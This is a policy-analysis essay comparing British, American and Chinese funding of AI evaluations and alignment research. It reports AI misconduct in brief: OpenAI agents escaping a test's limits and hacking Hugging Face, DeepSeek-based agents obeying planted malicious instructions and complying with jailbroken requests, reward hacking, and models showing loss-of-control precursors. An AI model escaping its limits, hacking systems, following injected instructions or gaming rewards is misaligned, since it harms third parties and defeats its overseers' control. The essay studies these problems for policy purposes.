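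The other proxy is grants to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes two smaller programmes besides the Alignment Project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total for one, and the Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* gives the number of awards for the other.

| Programme | Main subjects | Size of each grant | Total |
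|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Making AI systems behave as intended | £50,000 to £1 million | More than £27 million from all funders |
| Challenge Fund | Cyberattacks, misuse and attacks on AI systems | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Risks to finance, health care, transport and other systems that society depends on | Up to £200,000 | 20 awards, so at most £4 million |

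Alignment receives about three-quarters of this money, but almost certainly a much smaller share of the institute's whole effort. Testing an unreleased model requires an agreement with its developer and, for some subjects, access to secrets, so the institute has good reason to do that work itself. A mathematician at a university can study alignment without either, so it makes sense to pay for more of that work through grants.

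### Zero Energy

The institute tests how well models can hack by having them try to break into simulated computer networks called "ranges". In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyberdefence. It published the results from the hardest new range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

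Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range's designers followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network and, unlike the designers of earlier ranges, planted no weak route for models to find.

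In November the institute spent four days testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's cyber safeguards were off so that the testers could measure what it was capable of, rather than what the public would be able to do with it. It broke into the network in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

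The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the task was easier than attacking a similar company with an alert security team.

The results supported OpenAI's view that both models met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and led the NCSC to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now. Few alignment results could prompt a government agency to warn the whole country within a day or so. The European officials in RAND's exercises wanted independent technical capacity of this kind, and Zero Energy suggests why a minister would pay for it.

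It is harder to tell whether the test affected the release. The institute finished testing a few days before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and published its results about two weeks after. OpenAI may have taken the results into account, but it had already rated the model "Critical" by the time outsiders could read them. Britain also relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Three months later, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. If priority is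 measured by the power to stop a release, British evaluations have a much lower priority than their budget suggests.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the range to last much longer. It took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. An institute in this position has to keep building harder tests to measure the same risk. Its spending on evaluations could therefore rise quickly even if nobody there thought evaluations had become more important than alignment.

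### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and venture capital for start-ups working on alignment. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic.

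Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time. The government also argued that paying for alignment research would help Britain compete economically. It said people hesitate to use AI they don't trust, so solving alignment would speed up adoption and maintain Britain's "competitive edge". The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

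In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 awards and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute were among the other new backers. The government confirmed the funding at the New Delhi summit.

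The average award is about £450,000. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. The winning teams work in eight countries, in fields that include mathematics, economics, cognitive science and learning theory, the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for its "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

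Several of the fund's advisers are especially interested in proofs. In a statement published by the AI Security Institute, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln argues that provable guarantees suit a problem whose solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". If developers train a model to score well on a test for honesty, the training may reward any behaviour that passes, including lying in ways the test doesn't detect. A proof would also cover cases nobody thought to test, as long as its assumptions were true. For large models, however, it is very difficult even to define "honest" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

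The funded teams had less than a year between the announcement and December 2026, too little time to judge the fund by its results. The fund's future is also uncertain. In February, Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that a second round was expected to open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

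The fund's £27 million covers whole projects, and much of it came from other funders, including a fifth from OpenAI. Comparing the full amount with the institute's budget for 2025/26, of which it is about 41%, therefore overstates the government's annual contribution. If the British government paid half and the projects lasted two years (both invented figures), it would contribute £6.75 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the institute's annual budget. The cost of the institute's own alignment team, which advises the grant-holders, would be additional.

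OpenAI and Anthropic pay into a fund run by the institute that tests their models, which could raise the suspicion that it treats donors leniently. Nothing in the Zero Energy results suggests that it did, but the institute could answer the suspicion better if Parliament paid for the whole fund.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another public body, funds ambitious research that might well fail. It published the first plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, before the Alignment Project began. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page put the budget at £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's.

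The programme originally aimed to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. For an AI that helps to run a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of a safe state, such as no line carrying more than its limit. The AI would have to supply a proof that its plan kept the grid within that definition, and a much simpler program would check the proof. The operators would then need to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the definition, but not the AI.

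Technical Area 1 of the programme was to produce the mathematical languages and tools for this, and Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning that would use them. In 2025 ARIA invited teams to compete for £18 million to lead the second phase of the machine-learning work, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

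In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said the last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon without a dedicated team. ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no winner. It moved the effort to the mathematical tools. Nora Ammann later took over from Dalrymple and wrote a new plan.

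The programme now concentrates on applications, beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Secure software makes it harder for a misaligned agent to escape or do damage, but it does not make the agent pursue the right goals. The programme has therefore shifted somewhat from alignment towards security.

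Dalrymple's explanation was that ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because companies were already building what it had planned to pay for. This differs from the motive one might expect of a government in a race, which is to beat a rival. If Dalrymple was right, the race between companies made one piece of public safety research unnecessary, but if not, Britain gave up £18 million of work in the mistaken belief that someone else would do it.

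### Late and small, or a leading funder

The Alignment Project began 20 months after the institute opened and more than two years after the government promised its first £100 million. The planned second round did not open on time, and the Treasury's description of the new £120 million does not mention alignment. A new laboratory for biological threats will receive £100 million, nearly four times what all the Alignment Project's backers have given. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asks whether safety investment of this kind can keep pace with such a fast-growing industry. Irving had said much the same when launching the fund.

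On the other hand, the government created the institute to understand risks, and it could have left alignment research to the companies. It chose to set up a fund in the middle of the race, and persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with each other, to contribute. Canada and Australia joined through their own institutes. Alignment also looks less late once ARIA is included, because Safeguarded AI began a year before the institute changed its name. (Adding £59 million to £27 million would overstate the total, since ARIA is one of the fund's backers.)

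These facts are hard to reconcile with the claim that governments in a race neglect alignment research. They fit much better with the weaker claim that evaluation is the institute's main work and alignment is an addition to it. Britain is also an imperfect test of how racing affects research priorities. Its ministers want investment, a competitive edge and less dependence on foreign technology, but they are not trying to build the most capable model before the United States or China does.

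The government would have to publish the institute's staff and spending by team for each year since 2023, with tests for deception listed separately, to show how much alignment work the institute has added. It would also have to say how much of the £27 million came from British taxpayers and how it will divide the £120 million. If a third of the technical staff worked on alignment and the new money included a second round of grants, few people could still call the effort small. The Alignment Project would look more like a one-off if only ten of the hundred technical staff worked on alignment and all the new money went to testing.

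## The United States and federal safety research

Unlike Britain, the United States is trying to build the most capable models before its rivals do. In September 2026, shortly before he was due to host China's president in Washington, President Trump was asked whether he would support slowing AI development because of cybersecurity and safety fears. He cited China as his reason not to, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). At the end of the month, he backed industry self-regulation and promised to keep the American lead, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

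Trump's argument is about how fast companies develop AI. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States might lose its lead without making anyone safer. But this is no reason to spend less on alignment research, which the government could fund without slowing companies down. Trump's remarks therefore reveal little about which safety work his government prefers, and its institutions and budgets are better evidence.

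### From safety institute to standards centre

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which was to help carry out an executive order by President Biden. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the new centre's tasks.

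CAISI kept the institute's practice of making voluntary agreements with companies. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release and some research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

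| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Standards for safety, security and testing; ways to authenticate AI-generated content; test environments for researchers | Voluntary standards, mainly for security; evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Named risks | In Biden's order: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
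| Foreign models | Coordination with allies' institutes, but no task of assessing rivals' models | Assess adversaries' models, their adoption, hidden backdoors and the state of international competition |
| Companies | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 | Voluntary agreements with more companies |

CAISI's list of risks omits evasion of human control, the risk closest to alignment. The centre can still study it because the list begins with "such as", but a manager with little money will probably start with the risks the secretary named. The new tasks concerning rivals are much more specific. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

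The balance between evaluations and alignment research changed less. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the old office as defining AI risks and offering guidance on reducing them, and predicted that the new one would focus more on commercial potential while still evaluating safety. A few days before the change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft announcement that left the office's responsibilities largely unchanged. Neither administration made alignment research a main task. The agency already concentrated on tests, and the Trump administration gave them a second purpose, tracking China.

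### A small centre with a long list of tasks

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, because it adds half of a federal technology fund's $10 million loan, which covers two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that $10 million is about one-eighth of the annual budget of CAISI's British counterpart.

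IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for less than a third of the British institute's technical staff and leave nothing for computing power.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, even while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The money is for testing commercial AI, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing advanced Chinese models, and assessing the state of AI progress. One stated aim is American "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This stated aim is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can increase a government's spending on evaluations. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science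 official, also told Congress that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported.

Besides its difficulties with money, the centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. By November the head of NIST was acting director, and CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

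In September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

It is less clear what the centre may publish. In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes work on a Chinese model released in mid-August and two documents under the new name, a draft guide to uplift studies and a document about handling incidents while companies train and test models. ABC News therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. If the instruction applied only to American models, the government would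 be telling the public more about Chinese systems than about the ones most Americans use.

Evaluations have gained influence elsewhere in the government. Although Trump refuses to slow AI development for safety's sake, in June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In October he put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

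### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In its opening pages, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's recommendations fall under 30 headings, most of them about adoption, infrastructure, the workforce and regulation. Five are mainly about the United States' position against its rivals: exports of American AI to allies, Chinese influence in international bodies, and three kinds of control on sensitive technology. Two are about evaluations, and one about research on "interpretability, control, and robustness".

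Here, control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and robustness means that it works properly when someone tries to trick it. The three recommendations under the research heading are that the defence research agency DARPA should lead a programme on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), that the next national plan for AI research should give them priority, and that agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.

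Headings are only a crude measure of priority, but the ratio of two to one is less lopsided than the usual claim about racing governments would suggest. The reason given for the research is also interesting. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. So the wish to use AI against rivals became an argument for interpretability research. (The plan also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for "alignment" with Communist Party talking points, which is an entirely different meaning of the word.)

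### Following the money

The plan only recommends actions, and it gave the research programme no budget. IFP's estimates suggest how easily the programme could lose out. To carry out all its tasks under the plan, CAISI would need about $84 million a year. IFP's figures before computing, contracts and support staff are:

- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations
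- $10.2 million to share findings, shape international standards and work with industry
- $3.5 million to bring in AI experts, who would also work with researchers on interpretability, control and robustness

IFP also describes a limited version of the centre costing $26 million. It would run basic tests on American and foreign models, but could not work with DARPA or organise hackathons. The administration's request for 2027 is only slightly higher. If IFP is right, the request would pay for the evaluations in the plan but not for CAISI's part in the alignment-related research. IFP wants a larger budget for the centre, so it has some reason to stress what a smaller centre could not do. DARPA could also run the programme without CAISI.

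The federal government has funded such work before. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 the NSF awarded $10.9 million, part of it from the charity Open Philanthropy, for research on the safety of systems that learn from data. Both programmes began before the Action Plan, so they show that American agencies will fund this research, but not that the plan led them to fund more of it. In a letter on the 2027 budget, Members of the U.S. House (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's work on interpretability and testing, which they argued was critical to keeping America's "edge".

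Federal spending on alignment is hard to total. A grant for robust image recognition may or may not contribute to alignment, and NIST's slides on the 2027 request do not separate interpretability from other AI work. Even a generous total would probably be small compared with the money for using AI. The government has pledged $5 billion to promote AI in scientific research, 500 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

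Officials in the White House also point to China to justify this broader spending. They plan to move billions of dollars from universities to individual scientists and AI projects because China has caught up with American research spending, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*. Alignment researchers could benefit from some of the new resources. For example, a new NSF centre will give researchers more access to computing power, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. But alignment researchers will have to compete for it with everyone else who works on AI. Academics may also lose grants they now use for alignment work, since most of the money the White House wants to move comes from universities.

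### Testing DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are partly safety tests and partly a way of competing with China. The first major one, in September 2025, compared three models from the company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI presented the evaluation as a response to the Action Plan, which directs the centre to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

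The evaluators measured performance and cost on 19 benchmarks and found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. They also tested whether AI agents would follow malicious instructions planted by someone other than the user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluators also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

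Lutnick used the results to promote American products, announcing that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests could serve that purpose and still be sound. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether a stranger can hijack it, whichever country it comes from. But a comparison of American and Chinese models is much less help to a hospital choosing between two American ones.

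The hijacking test measured behaviour as well as capabilities, because it checked whether an agent kept to its user's wishes when someone else interfered. But it was mostly a test of security, since the danger came from an outside attacker. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still deceive its user.

Later reports closely examine the gap between the two countries. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's report on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, explains how it makes such comparisons. The evaluators use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has about a 91% chance. The evaluators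 can then look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

Officials who want tighter controls on chip exports can use this number to judge whether the existing controls are working. It also matters to people who want the industry to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who led a call in September to "pace the frontier", thinks the United States can slow down only to the extent that China will not catch up. A lead of eight months would then be roughly the upper limit on the delay, although comparing released models does not show what either side has kept private. Participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise wanted this kind of information about China's progress.

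The evaluations are not always favourable to American companies or unfavourable to Chinese ones. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks. CAISI later found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing cyberattacks. This finding is useful both for defending networks and for assessing a competitor.

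Despite rivalry, CAISI tests American models, under its agreements with companies, as well as foreign ones. In October 2026, the company Scale published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Federal agencies can use the benchmark to judge the danger from any model.

### Three bills on frontier AI

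CAISI's existence still depends on the executive branch. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A similar provision in an earlier draft law would have required the centre's director to oversee assessments of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft was bipartisan, so interest in testing competitors' models extends beyond the Trump administration.

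Three broader proposals were also before Congress in early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
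| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests before internal or external use, and compliance with government standards |

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with members of both parties, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). FAI said the July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The bill has since changed, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current texts.

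The main provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe concern tests, approvals, standards and liability, and none would fund alignment research. The proposals resemble the Trump administration's policy in this respect, even though Democrats wrote most of them and they would restrict companies far more. American politicians who disagree about how much to regulate AI seem to agree that evaluations are the main tool.

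The SAFE AI Act could still increase spending on alignment, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company whose agents sometimes break into other people's systems would then have a financial reason to find out why. CAISI could also require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of AI development and to limit how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would reduce the pressure to release a model before researchers understood it, but they would revive the objection about China that Trump made in September. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months.

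## China's safety research and its talks with Washington

The Chinese government is no more eager than Trump to slow AI development. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). As in the American case, this is weak evidence of which safety work the government prefers. The actions of China's researchers, officials and companies are better evidence.

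### Counting papers

Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. It found about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Of the 28 research groups that Concordia considers most important, 20 are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

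The category covers much more than alignment research. Concordia's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gives examples such as making models forget dangerous information, studying the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and testing for power-seeking. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, has since featured papers on safer protein models and on agents that copy themselves. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, added agent security and interpretability. Tests for power-seeking evaluate alignment, but making models forget dangerous biology guards against misuse, so the total of 57 papers doesn't show how many were about making models pursue the intended goals.

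The rise from 36 to 57 papers doesn't establish a trend, because it compares only two months. If papers appeared independently and at a steady rate, two months would differ by this much only about 3% of the time. But papers cluster around conference deadlines, which makes large differences more common, and April and June fall at different points in the academic year. The comparison also omits the nine months in between, and its result depends on the starting month. If May 2025 had produced 60 papers (an invented figure), a comparison starting one month earlier would show a slight fall.

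Growth over a longer period is more plausible. In 2024 Concordia reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over six months, and named only 11 key groups. A six-month average is much less sensitive to deadlines, so output has probably risen a good deal since then, if Concordia still selects papers roughly the same way. Safety's share of Chinese AI research may still not have grown, because the whole field has been expanding.

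### Who pays for the research

Most Chinese universities are public, so the state probably pays many of these researchers' salaries. But none of the published counts shows how much public money goes to alignment research, and there is no Chinese figure to compare with the £27 million of Britain's Alignment Project. State grant records might help, though labels such as "trustworthy AI" could make them as hard to sort as American grants.

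Private money is also hard to trace. Chinese charities received about 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not separate out AI safety. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, who writes about China's safety community, described the funding of independent researchers as "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap because they have to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. A Chinese scientist who wants to work on alignment therefore usually needs a job at a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company, and these institutions largely decide which research agendas get staff.

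China also has a counterpart to the national AI safety institutes, called CnAISDA. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions, while Chinese leaders' immediate priority was innovation to help the economy grow. If so, China set up a safety body partly for diplomatic reasons, which have little to do with beating a rival to advanced AI.

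### Laws, standards, plans and essays

Chinese official texts differ greatly in legal force, and the ones with the strongest language about losing control of AI have the least.

China's binding rules deal mostly with products already in use. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. A recent Supreme People's Court opinion may matter more for alignment. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under the opinion, providers of generative AI programs are liable only if they are at fault. The official commentary adds that as systems become more autonomous, developers and providers owe more care relative to users.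 Companies that sell autonomous agents therefore have some reason to learn how to control them.

Standards are more specific than laws, but companies can often choose whether to follow them. The main standards committee, TC260, has a new working group on AI safety, led by the director of Shanghai AI Lab, Zhou Bowen. At its first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The committee's priorities for the year include agents, guardrails, grading AI applications by security, and assessing how mature a company's security is, according to AI Safety in China. Most of these call for tests or safeguards. Some standards for agents could also encourage research on making agents behave as intended.

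TC260 also produces the AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes risks and possible responses. The third version came out in September 2026 and explicitly covers loss of control, as Thorbecke notes. The framework is a policy document and does not require companies to fund anything.

In November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The effect of this plan will depend on the laws that follow. Several groups of legal scholars have drafted model laws, but these have no official force.

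*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in *Qiushi* can show officials which concerns are acceptable to voice, but it doesn't fund research or set rules.

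Concern about AI risk varies within the Chinese system. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier acknowledged that people might lose control of AGI but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That reason does not depend on competition with the United States, so a government that expects dangerous systems to arrive late might put off alignment research even if it had no rival.

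Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July 2026. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* wondered whether signals such as Xi's speech would lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter regulation. Announcements since then have mostly been about regulation. Concordia's April count came before the speech, so it can't show whether researchers responded.

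### What companies test and publish

Chinese companies have published little evidence that they prioritise safety evaluations. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for nine by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

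The count is good evidence that Chinese companies rarely published safety results, but weaker evidence that they rarely tested their models, because they may have tested many of them privately. It also gives a minor release from 2021 as much weight as a flagship model from 2026, and it doesn't include American companies for comparison.

Several companies changed their practice in late 2026. Thorbecke describes five cases:

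- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks, which no other major Chinese AI company had done before.
- DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

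In these five cases, the companies first chose to run tests and limit misuse. A columnist picked the cases to illustrate a change, so they can't show how far it has spread. DeepSeek's assessment comes closest to alignment, although whether a model could escape is a separate question from whether it would try.

Some Chinese companies work on alignment as well. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. Reward hacking is a central problem in alignment research, and DeepSeek has a commercial reason to solve it because customers want agents that complete their tasks. These examples don't show how much either company spends on such work.

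Outside testers have also become more active. CAICT, a state think tank, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A certificate may help a company win customers, so an evaluation can be worth paying for even when no regulator requires it. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic components of a loss of control were already present and measurable. Concordia AI concluded from its own test results for early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies may have put more effort into preventing misuse, or loss of control may be the harder problem.

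### A race for adoption

If Chinese developers compete mainly to make AI cheap, efficient and widely used, as Brookings describes, some kinds of safety work will pay much better than others. A bank that wants to use an AI agent needs to know that strangers can't hijack it and that it won't invent transactions, but the bank is unlikely to ask for research on controlling a superintelligence. TC260's interest in agents, guardrails and application security fits this kind of competition.

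A company that releases its model's weights can't rely on filters on its own servers, so it has more reason to make the model itself less dangerous, for instance by training it to be worse at cyberattacks. It also has a reason to study how to stop users from undoing such changes with further training.

This argument has limits. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation on safety, so at least one prominent developer is thinking well beyond cheap agents. A race for adoption could also push a company to release an agent before anyone understands its failures, just as a race for superintelligence could. The two races probably differ in which failures the company studies first.

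### The autumn talks

The two governments had not talked directly about AI safety for two years when Trump visited China in May 2026. He and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The first dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

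Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither government agreed to slow AI development.

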